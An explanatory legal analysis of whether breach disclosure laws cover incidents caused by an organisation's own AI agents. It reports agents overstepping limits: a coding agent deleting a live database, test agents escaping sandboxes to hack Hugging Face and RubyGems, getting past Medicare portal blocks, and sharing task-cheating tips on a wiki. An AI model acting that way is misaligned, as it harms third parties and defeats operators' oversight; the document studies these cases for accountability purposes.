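# Do existing breach disclosure laws cover harms caused by an organisation's own AI agents?

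## What a disclosure duty consists of, and what an AI agent changes

Breach and incident disclosure laws require an organisation to report security failures that affect its data or computer systems. Depending on the law, it must tell a regulator, the people whose data are at stake, investors or the public. All 50 American states have breach notification laws, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The European Union has had a general duty of this kind since 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with hackers, thieves and careless employees in mind.

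An AI agent does not fit that picture well. It plans and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. In 2026, several agents did serious things that the organisations running them had not wanted. In July, for example, OpenAI said that its own agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. Whether the law obliged anyone to report such an event is hard to settle, because each disclosure law sets its own conditions and an event may meet only some of them.

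### The six parts, and a stolen laptop

A disclosure duty has six parts. It specifies who must report, what kind of event triggers the duty (the trigger), and usually how severe the event must be before it needs reporting (the threshold). It also specifies the deadline and when it starts to run (the clock), who receives the report, and what the report must contain. The first three parts determine whether anyone must report at all, and the last three determine how useful the report is to its recipient.

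Suppose a thief takes a laptop from the car of an online shop's employee. The laptop holds an unencrypted file with the names, card numbers and security codes of several thousand customers, some in California and some in Spain. The shop's shares trade in New York. At least three laws may apply. The first is California's original breach statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). The second is the GDPR, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). The third is the disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Merken and Scarcella summarise.

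| Part | California, as passed in 2002 | GDPR | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | A business operating in California that owns or licenses the data | The controller: the organisation that decides why and how to use the data | A public company |
| Trigger | Unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises personal information | A personal data breach | A cybersecurity incident |
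| Threshold | Reasonable belief that an unauthorised person has unencrypted data of certain listed kinds | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The incident is material to investors |
| Clock | Without unreasonable delay after discovery | 72 hours, where feasible, after becoming aware | Four business days after the company finds the incident material |
| Recipient | The California residents affected | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Investors |
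| Contents | Not specified | Nature and rough size of the breach, a contact point, likely consequences, measures taken | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company |

The shop must write to its Californian customers. The statute covers much more than network attacks, and FindLaw's *Discosure Of Security Breaches Required By New California Privacy Legislation* gives stolen hard drives and disks as an example. The shop must also notify a European regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The EDPB considers a controller "aware" once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. In the EDPB's example of a lost USB key, the 72 hours start when the controller realises the key is gone, even if it never learns whether anyone read the contents. The shop will probably not tell investors, since one laptop is seldom material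 to a listed company.

If the shop had encrypted the file, the Californian duty would not have applied, because the statute covers only unencrypted data. Under the GDPR, encryption could have kept the breach below the risk threshold for notification, because a thief who cannot read the file poses little risk to anybody, at least if the shop has another copy. The shop would still have to record the loss in an internal register (EDPB, 2025).

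The triggers rest on three properties that security law protects: confidentiality (data stays secret), integrity (it stays correct) and availability (those who need it can reach it). A thief who opens the customer file breaches its confidentiality. If the laptop held the only copy, the shop has also suffered a breach of availability, and if someone tampers with the records before returning them, a breach of integrity. The EDPB sorts personal data breaches under the same headings and stresses that one event can fall under several. It also shows why trigger and threshold need separate treatment. A hospital that loses access to patient records for a few hours may have to cancel operations, while a media company with the same outage sends its newsletter late. Both have lost availability, but the EDPB sees a likely risk to people only in the hospital's case.

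### Why legislatures wrote these laws

California's legislators were worried about identity theft. In the findings of Senate Bill 1386, they cited the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, up 108 percent from the year before, and argued that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2003) complained that some organisations had kept silent for weeks or months after a break-in, out of embarrassment or indifference. The law therefore required organisations to notify customers directly, who could then watch their accounts or cancel their cards.

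California's 2002 statute did not require organisations to notify any regulator. *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, records that only a later law specified what a notice must include and required notice to the state Attorney General. So for most of a decade, the statute gave no public body the job of collecting and comparing the notices.

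The GDPR required notification to a regulator from the start, though its aim remained close to California's. According to the EDPB, notification allows the regulator to advise on whether to warn people, or order the controller to do so, and allows the people warned to protect themselves. The EDPB also calls notification a tool for enhancing compliance. Other laws have different aims. The EU's NIS2 Directive is meant to keep essential services such as energy, transport and health care running. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside the GDPR as binding on companies that provide agents. Securities rules exist so that investors can take bad news into account when pricing a company's shares.

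No legislature made any of these laws mainly to help other organisations learn how a failure happened, and the required contents reflect this. Investors learn the scope of the incident and its likely cost. A European regulator learns more, but the GDPR's minimum list does not expressly require an account of the cause. That omission hardly matters for a stolen laptop, because people already understand how laptops get stolen.

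### What an agent is, and where it strains the laws

Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent". They describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses outside tools such as databases, browsers and payment systems, carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) gives the example of an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, looks up exchange rates and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. The organisation that runs the agent is its operator. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and a developer that runs an agent itself is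 also the operator.

In the usual picture behind security reporting, described in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a malicious actor exploits a weakness in a system and the system's operator is the victim. Human error is a familiar variation, such as an email sent to the wrong address or a laptop left on a train. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers while pursuing an assigned task, the harm instead starts with the agent's operator and affects an outsider.

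How far this matters depends on the wording of each law, and the assumption seems to reflect professional habit more than the GDPR. The EDPB notes in a footnote that security incidents include internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as attacks from outside. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that it will read, a technique known as prompt injection. The AEPD accordingly separates threats that arise from an organisation's own authorised use of an agent, such as poor control over its reasoning, from those that come through unauthorised interference. An operator who finds a leaked file may not know for some time which kind of threat caused the leak.

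Pustozerova and colleagues explain that finding out what went wrong is slow because an agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas an older AI system might have failed on a single input. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information and so leaves out what an investigator would most want, such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. A report on an agent incident therefore loses a lot of useful information if it omits the cause.

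Valid credentials cause a different difficulty. Many triggers depend on the word "unauthorised", which works fairly well for human staff because outsiders have no authority, while employees have a login and a job description. Under Senate Bill 1386, no breach occurs when an "employee or agent" of a business acquires personal information in good faith and for the business's purposes, provided nobody then misuses or improperly discloses it. (In 2002, "agent" meant a person or firm acting on the business's behalf.) A software agent told to tidy up a sales report might use its valid login to copy the full customer database into its working memory as a step towards finishing the task. It would be pursuing the company's goal, but no one at the company would have decided that it should have those records, and it is not at all clear what good faith would mean for software. The login shows what the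 agent could reach, which for an agent with broad permissions may be far more than anyone meant it to use.

Disclosure laws also tend to equate harm with compromised data or systems, but an agent can do damage without compromising either. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan mention unauthorised purchases. Suppose the travel agent in the Spanish example books forty hotel rooms instead of one. The company has a large bill, but the booking data are still confidential and available, and their integrity is intact because they correctly record what the agent ordered. Intrusions can also fall outside personal data laws. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that most of the reported attacks by runaway agents exposed no personal data. Merken and Scarcella conclude that an American company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there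 is no data breach, no effect on investors, no consumer harm and no industry-specific rule.

### Whose act it is, and who pays for it

An operator cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its agent, because software has no legal personality and so cannot own property, be a party to a lawsuit or owe anybody a notification. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing data, so the processing remains attributable to the controller or processor that deploys it. The Dutch regulator has also warned organisations that they stay fully accountable for the agents they deploy. In the AEPD's travel example, the employer would have to answer the same data protection questions whether the trip was arranged by an agent, an office assistant or an outside travel agency.

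English private law has the same starting point. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which published it in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the statement, AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so the law must allocate responsibility to others, and existing English law can generally do so without a new regime.

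Attribution is simpler still for disclosure, because the duty usually depends on an organisation's role in relation to the data. California's statute applies to the business that owns or licenses the data. The GDPR places the duty on the controller. If a supplier discovers a breach of data it handles for the controller, it must alert the controller, which remains legally responsible for notification. Neither law requires proof that anyone intended the breach.

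An operator can be responsible for something it never permitted. Treating an AI agent's act as the operator's own therefore doesn't make the act authorised, even though the files belong to the operator. Employers answer for their employees too, yet Senate Bill 1386 exempts only acquisition in good faith and for the business's purposes, which implies that an employee who takes customer records for other reasons can cause a breach.

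A duty to notify is also distinct from liability for the harm. The online shop may have done everything a careful business would do and still have to report the theft. A personal data breach is not necessarily an infringement of the GDPR, as the EDPB notes. Failing to report one that meets the threshold is an infringement, with fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover. If the shop's security was also poor, the regulator can punish that as a separate infringement. In the example of the forty hotel rooms, the company may well owe the hotel money but have no breach to report.

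A company can be innocent of hacking and still have 72 hours to notify a regulator, so uncertainty about who is liable for an AI agent's actions is less of a problem for disclosure. The Law Commission of England and Wales, the government's law reform adviser, has warned of "liability gaps" in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). Fischer and Presta see such a gap in the main American hacking statute, which requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. They argue that when an agent acts by itself, there is no clear responsible party. Merken and Scarcella are less sure, since prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

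## Establishing what the agent did: six real cases

The disclosure duties that apply to an incident depend on which systems the agent reached, what it did there and who noticed. It helps to establish these facts before consulting any statute, because investigators who start from a single law tend to collect only the facts that matter under it. Six questions cover most of what investigators need.

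1. Whose systems did the agent touch? They may belong to the operator, a supplier or a stranger, and often to several of these at once.
2. What access had the operator given it? What the operator meant to allow, what the agent's credentials technically allowed and what the agent obtained for itself can all differ.
3. Did the agent read, change or destroy personal data? These affect confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively, so it is not enough to record that an incident "involved data".
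4. Did a service stop, for whom, and for how long?
5. Did anyone outside the operator suffer harm, even if only lost time?
6. When did the operator know, and what exactly did it know then? Staff may notice an agent misbehaving weeks before they learn that it has a victim.

The same questions apply to small incidents. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, mentioned one in its newsletter. A man asked an agent running on the program OpenClaw to book him into a gym class, and the agent hacked into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waitlist. The system belonged to a third party, and the user had presumably given the agent only his own login. A waitlist is a list of people, so the agent probably altered personal data. It may not have interrupted any service. The most likely victim is another member who lost a place, and the user may not have known about it until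 somebody complained.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a startup whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On 24 April, by the dating in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. With a single command it deleted the live database and the backups. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, so PocketOS was the operator and Anthropic the developer. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, made the deletion public the next day. (Some outlets date the deletion itself to 25 April, but Crane's post of that day places it "yesterday afternoon".)

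PocketOS kept the data on servers rented from a cloud provider, Railway. The agent accessed the data with a token, a kind of software key, that it had found while working. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, PocketOS had not realised that the token would permit such a deletion. The token was therefore valid, but nobody at the company had meant the agent to use it that way.

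Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that PocketOS lost months of consumer data and had a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* described the company starting to rebuild what it could by hand, and The Verge reported that it eventually got the data back. The accounts describe data being destroyed, and none describes an outsider reading it. The incident was therefore a loss of availability, with some risk to integrity because people who reconstruct bookings by hand make mistakes. Software that handles reservations and payments can hardly work without renters' names, so the lost records almost certainly included personal data.

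The harm went beyond PocketOS. Crane wrote that some of the rental firms "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The Verge advised some caution about the details because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of its behaviour. The evidence for the deletion and the outage does not depend on that explanation, and these are the events relevant to a disclosure law.

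### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well some of its models could hack. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, and had meant them to stay off the internet. OpenAI (2026) first reported on 21 July that the agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

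The agents' access to Hugging Face was clearly unauthorised, because OpenAI had given them no authority over anything there. Some of the credentials they used worked, and their owners had left them exposed on the public internet, but that did not give OpenAI the right to use them. The agents also entered four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The incident also harmed OpenAI's own research systems.

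Hugging Face learned in stages what the agents had taken. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had gone to the police and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. It did not yet know whose agents these were or which model they ran on. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later findings that the customer content involved amounted to five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that the only customer records read were operational metadata from search queries.

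Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five is easy to misread because it counts only customer content. The agents also reached an internal database and opened stores of secrets, one of which held 136 keys. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets, including a 16-megabyte archive that one agent encrypted first. They modified one private code repository, but the change never reached a release.

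The agents clearly breached confidentiality, above all for credentials and source code. It is less clear whether they read personal data, which depends partly on whether anyone could connect the search records to particular people. Hugging Face apologised in its first notice for any disruption but described no service outage. At OpenAI, the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out an internal server for software packages on 4 July, before the break-in, but the company's products kept running.

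It is much harder to say when OpenAI knew. The answer could be any of several dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and exchange messages with other agents.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
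- On 5 July, after the server failed, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, having read Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe.
- On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face.

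On the first three dates, OpenAI knew that agents were escaping their controls, but it could not have known of the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, which the agents did not enter until 11 July. If the disclosure period runs from awareness of harm to Hugging Face, it starts on 20 July, about eight weeks later than if it ran from awareness of the loss of control. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

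The basic account is fairly trustworthy because the two companies worked from separate records. They made the connection on 20 July because OpenAI found credentials among the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, for a narrower outside check on the agents' behaviour, but it set the terms itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and that the reviewers had only a few days on site. The review also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

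The episode led other developers to search their own records. Anthropic found that several of its models had broken into companies from test environments it had believed were sealed, and it disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Meta then found that its models had done the same, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

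### RubyGems and a German wiki

Before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library from which programmers download packages written in the language Ruby. On 11 May the agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, according to Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, gives the number as 2,000. The agents tried to steal users' API keys, which let software act on a user's behalf, but Kitts and colleagues do not know whether they succeeded. The agents also ran code on RubyDoc.info, a documentation site. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, notes that many of the packages used that site to collect public material from British government websites.

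RubyGems noticed almost at once but did not know the operator's name. A member of its security team announced a major attack on 12 May, and the library temporarily stopped accepting new sign-ups.

Later that month agents began posting on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. They used its pages as a message board to share tips for cheating on the tasks that OpenAI had set them. In Willison's timeline, the first posts date from 24 May, and a moderator began removing them on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made some 13,000 edits in a week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts.

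Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents had as much permission as any member of the public. What they did there was unwelcome, but it takes some argument to call it unauthorised access. RubyGems also accepts uploads from strangers, but it gives nobody permission to go after other users' keys, so the attempt to do so is a much clearer case of unauthorised access. The known harm on the wiki was clutter and lost moderator time. At RubyGems, staff spent hours fighting the attack and new users could not register. If the agents did obtain keys, the harm could be much worse.

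OpenAI's part in both episodes became public only in September, through outsiders. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, published its study of the wiki on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan writes that it did so only after Reuters had reported the story, with unnamed employees saying that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied any pressure. The company did not say when it had learned of the activity. The researchers think it probably found out in June, because the edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the wiki. The European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but not when it arrived.

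According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a traditional security incident, because it had security consequences for OpenAI and others, and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. It treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that the models had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing misalignment incidents. The distinction is reasonable as a description, but in practice it also meant that OpenAI's own label determined whether anyone outside the company heard about an incident.

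The second label fits the RubyGems case badly, since RubyGems' own staff had publicly called the event an attack. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, who had also worked on the wiki study, attributed it to OpenAI's agents. They relied on the packages, many of which had "oai" in a name or an email address and fetched the same sort of material as the wiki agents had, by similar means. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thinks either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, or it had found it and chose not to get in touch. Constantin reports OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign. That may well be true, but it describes what OpenAI asked the agents to do rather than the actions RubyGems had to deal with.

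The investigation also shows roughly how much outsiders can establish. Kitts and colleagues worked entirely from packages that anyone can download, without the agents' written reasoning. They could tell whose systems the agents had touched and roughly what the agents had tried to do, but not what access OpenAI had meant to allow or when it found out. Answering those questions requires the operator's records. There may be more to find, as Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had traced the agents to a dozen further websites.

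### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its statistics portal lets anyone download aggregate figures anonymously. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the portal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page. Whether the agent's access was authorised is easier to answer here than in the wiki case, because the portal had blocked it from the non-public parts.

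OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what happened next. According to OpenAI, as summarised in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the model accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server. Forensic investigators were still looking into this when Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September. Both said there was no evidence of access to anyone's Medicare or patient records.

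Whether the agent wrote files to the server is disputed, and the answer affects what the government must do. If the agent only read statistics and file names, it breached the confidentiality of some government information, probably mundane. If it also wrote files, the government has an integrity problem too, and must check what those files are and whether they changed anything. On present evidence, neither version involves personal data.

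Albanese's complaint was mostly about the delay. Novaknown counts 84 days between the access and OpenAI's notice to the government, which puts the notice at about 10 September, the week after the wiki story broke. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that the prime minister criticised how the company responded. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that he questioned the delay and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The date of the notice mattered more than usual because the government had not noticed the access itself and so could not begin a forensic search earlier.

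### A false tip and a post on GitHub

In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. Anthropic was again both developer and operator. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

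The agent sent detectives a false statement through a tip line that accepts messages from anyone, so it did not have to break into anything. It took no data and stopped no service. The tip was marked as spam and wasted little more than somebody's time, but a more plausible one might have sent an investigation in the wrong direction. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

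The last case did even less damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with a model trained for long tasks and used internally on a limited scale. In the most striking example, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, the model found a genuine improvement while working on a public AI benchmark. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model left its test environment to do both. OpenAI paused access to the model, added new tests and monitoring, and later restored limited access.

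In this case, the operator had stated the limits of the agent's permission, and the agent exceeded them. It is hard to identify a victim, because the agent released only its own result, which belonged to OpenAI, and the people running the benchmark received the kind of contribution they had asked for. The same act would have been a leak if the results had contained a customer's records or a trade secret, and nothing in the agent's behaviour suggests that it would have checked for these first.

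### How long the incidents stayed hidden

The third case consists of two separate episodes, so there are seven sets of dates, all in 2026.

| Episode | Event | When the operator knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 24 April | By 25 April | 25 April, from the founder |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with signs of trouble from late May | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
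| RubyGems | 11 May | Unclear | 12 May, from RubyGems; OpenAI's role on 11 September, from researchers |
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Probably June; OpenAI did not say | 4 September, from researchers and the press |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By about 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Within about two months | 9 October, from Anthropic |
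| GitHub post | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI |

The operator was the first to disclose the incident in only three of the seven cases: PocketOS, the police tip and the GitHub post. Nobody could have overlooked the PocketOS deletion, because the company's customers had lost their software. Security staff at Hugging Face and RubyGems caught the intrusions within days but could not identify the operator. That took about a week from the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had its own alert to follow up, and four months at RubyGems, where it required the help of a group of volunteers. Where the agents broke nothing and only left or collected text on a public website, as on the wiki, the Medicare portal and the police site, the public did not find out for two to four months.

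### Victims, data and services

The cases appear below in order of victim: first the operator itself, then private organisations outside it, then public bodies.

| Episode | Victim | Data affected | Service affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post | Nobody outside; at most OpenAI | The model's own test result, made public | None outside; OpenAI paused the model |
| PocketOS | The operator, the rental firms that use its software, and probably their customers | Customer records deleted and later recovered; no known disclosure | 30-hour outage |
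| Hugging Face | An outside company, holders of four accounts elsewhere, and OpenAI itself | Credentials, private code, internal data, five customer datasets and search metadata | No known outage at Hugging Face; an internal OpenAI server failed earlier |
| RubyGems | An outside software library and its users | Attempted theft of users' keys, outcome unknown | New sign-ups paused |
| German wiki | An outside community website | Thousands of unwanted edits; no known personal data | No known outage; moderators had to clean up |
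| Medicare portal | A foreign government | Non-public statistics and file names; files possibly written to a server; no known patient records | None known |
| Philadelphia tip | A city police force | One false report; nothing taken | None known |

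## Were personal data affected? The European rules

PocketOS's agent almost certainly deleted information about identifiable people, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face may have read some. The main EU law for such events is the GDPR, which binds organisations established in the EU and many outside it that offer goods or services to people there. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of a breach and its 72-hour reporting deadline when it left the EU.

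### What counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR sets three conditions for a personal data breach. Security must have failed, the failure must have led to one of several listed effects, and the data must be personal.

The easiest condition to check is usually whether the data are personal. Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, so a booking number counts if the company can look up who made the booking. The aggregate health statistics that OpenAI's agent read on the Medicare portal do not count. The condition does not depend on how badly the agent behaved. Breaking into a server to copy source code is much worse than looking at a gym's waitlist, but only the waitlist contains people's names.

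The listed effects are destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure and unauthorised access. Destruction, loss and alteration do not have to be unauthorised, only "accidental or unlawful", so an agent with every permission it needed can still cause a breach by deleting the wrong table. Under the GDPR, the PocketOS deletion would have qualified as a breach whether or not PocketOS meant its agent to use the token it found.

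Even a temporary loss of access to personal data is enough for a breach. The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022 make an exception for planned maintenance, because a company that takes its own database offline on schedule has not had a security failure. An agent that runs a scheduled upgrade therefore causes no breach, but one that starts the same upgrade unasked and locks out staff probably does.

The requirement that security must have failed excludes a good deal of bad behaviour. Processing data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but is not a breach unless a security incident occurs, according to *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a commentary by the Munich IT lawyer Thomas Helbing. Suppose a retailer with no legal basis for doing so tells its agent to send insurance offers to everyone who ever bought a cot. If the agent does exactly that and no safeguard fails, a regulator could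 fine the retailer, but there is no breach to notify.

The failure need not involve an attacker. Helbing treats carelessness and targeted hacking alike, and his examples include faulty data migration and accidental deletion. It is easy to imagine a coding agent causing either. The EDPB's guidelines contain similar cases. In one, somebody sends the data of a large number of students to the wrong mailing list, which has more than a thousand recipients. In another, a hosting company finds a coding error that lets any user open any other user's account details.

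An insider can also cause a breach. In Guidelines 01/2021, an earlier set of worked examples, the EDPB describes an employee who is about to leave a company and copies its clients' contact details from a database needed for the job. Months later, the former employee uses them to win clients for a new business. The EDPB treats the copying as a breach of confidentiality that the company must report to the regulator, even though the login was valid.

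### When an agent reads more than its task requires

Of the EDPB's examples, the departing employee comes closest to the hardest question about agents. Suppose a retailer's customer service agent receives a complaint about a late sofa. Its login gives it access to the whole customer database. To see whether others have had the same trouble, it reads the files of 3,000 customers, including notes in which some of them explain an illness or a debt. It then answers the complaint well and sends nothing to anyone else. Nobody at the retailer wanted it to read those files, but it didn't bypass any access controls to do so.

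This is arguably a breach of security, because authorisation depends on what the retailer meant to allow, and a login enforces that only roughly. The GDPR's security principle, in Article 5(1)(f), includes protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing" as well as against loss and damage. Article 32 requires organisations to ensure that people with access to personal data process them only on instructions. Regulators have applied these rules to snooping by staff. In 2019 the Dutch authority fined a hospital in The Hague €460,000 (later reduced by a court) for weak security, after dozens of employees had opened a well-known patient's file without needing to. If an employee with a valid password can gain unauthorised access, it seems odd that an agent with one could not.

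The opposing argument is that nobody gained access to anything. If an agent is only a technical means of processing data, as the Spanish authority holds, the retailer read its own customer files without a good reason. The precedents about staff fit this case less well than they first appear to, because the staff had their own motives. The departing employee wanted the data for a rival business, and the hospital workers were curious. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors treat an employee who obtains data without permission for private purposes as a third party. The sofa agent had no private purposes, so it is hard to see who the third party would be. Article 32's duty about instructions is also hard to apply to an agent, because it refers to natural persons.

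That leaves a breach of purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may collect data only for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) applies this rule to agents. In its example, an agent with access to a fitness tracker starts by counting steps and ends up inferring burnout or a heart condition, which may be the sort of "further processing" that the GDPR was meant to prevent. Under the GDPR, a controller is supposed to check whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but an agent does not stop mid-task to make that check.

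The regulators' papers on agents mostly support the same reading, but they don't settle the matter. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly and that agents may process more data than their tasks need. The Spanish authority warns of "purpose drift" when one agent serves several activities, and Inside Privacy reports that the authority recommends keeping the agent's memory for each activity separate. These concerns are about purpose and necessity. But the Spanish guidance also treats poor control over an agent as a separate threat, which a regulator could easily call a security failure.

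The most workable test is probably whether the agent exceeded a limit set by the operator. If the retailer had confined the agent to the complainant's file, by a technical restriction or a clear written instruction, and the agent read the others anyway, a safeguard failed and the access was unauthorised. If the retailer gave it the whole database and a vague request to sort out complaints, the problem is mainly one of purpose. An operator that sets no limits will therefore seldom have a breach to report. Article 32 partly addresses this problem, because giving a complaints agent access to every customer's notes may itself be inadequate security, for which the regulator can fine the retailer even if nobody had to report a breach.

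The dispute does not arise once the data reach somebody else. An agent often runs on a developer's servers, so the files it reads may leave the retailer's systems, and it may pass parts of them to outside tools it has chosen itself. These transfers may be lawful if a contract covers the recipient. Otherwise they are likely to be unauthorised disclosures. The agent's long-term memory can also lead to a disclosure later. If the agent stores a note about one customer's debts and mentions it to another customer a month later, a disclosure has clearly taken place.

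If nothing leaves the company, the risk to the 3,000 customers is probably low, so the retailer would not have to notify anyone. Classifying the event as a personal data breach would then only determine whether the retailer must enter it in its breach register. A careful controller would enter it anyway, because the entry takes little effort and will be useful if the agent does the same thing again with worse results.

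### Whom to tell, and how quickly

Under Articles 33 and 34, the controller must document every breach in its internal register, including the facts, the effects and what it did about them, and the regulator may ask to see the entries. The controller must also notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, it must also tell the people affected, in plain language.

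The controller judges the risk itself, based on how severe and how likely the harm could be. According to Helbing, the harms that the GDPR lists include identity theft, financial loss, discrimination, damage to reputation and loss of control over one's own data. The EDPB also considers how sensitive the data are, how easily somebody could identify the people affected, how many there are, and whether they include children or other vulnerable groups.

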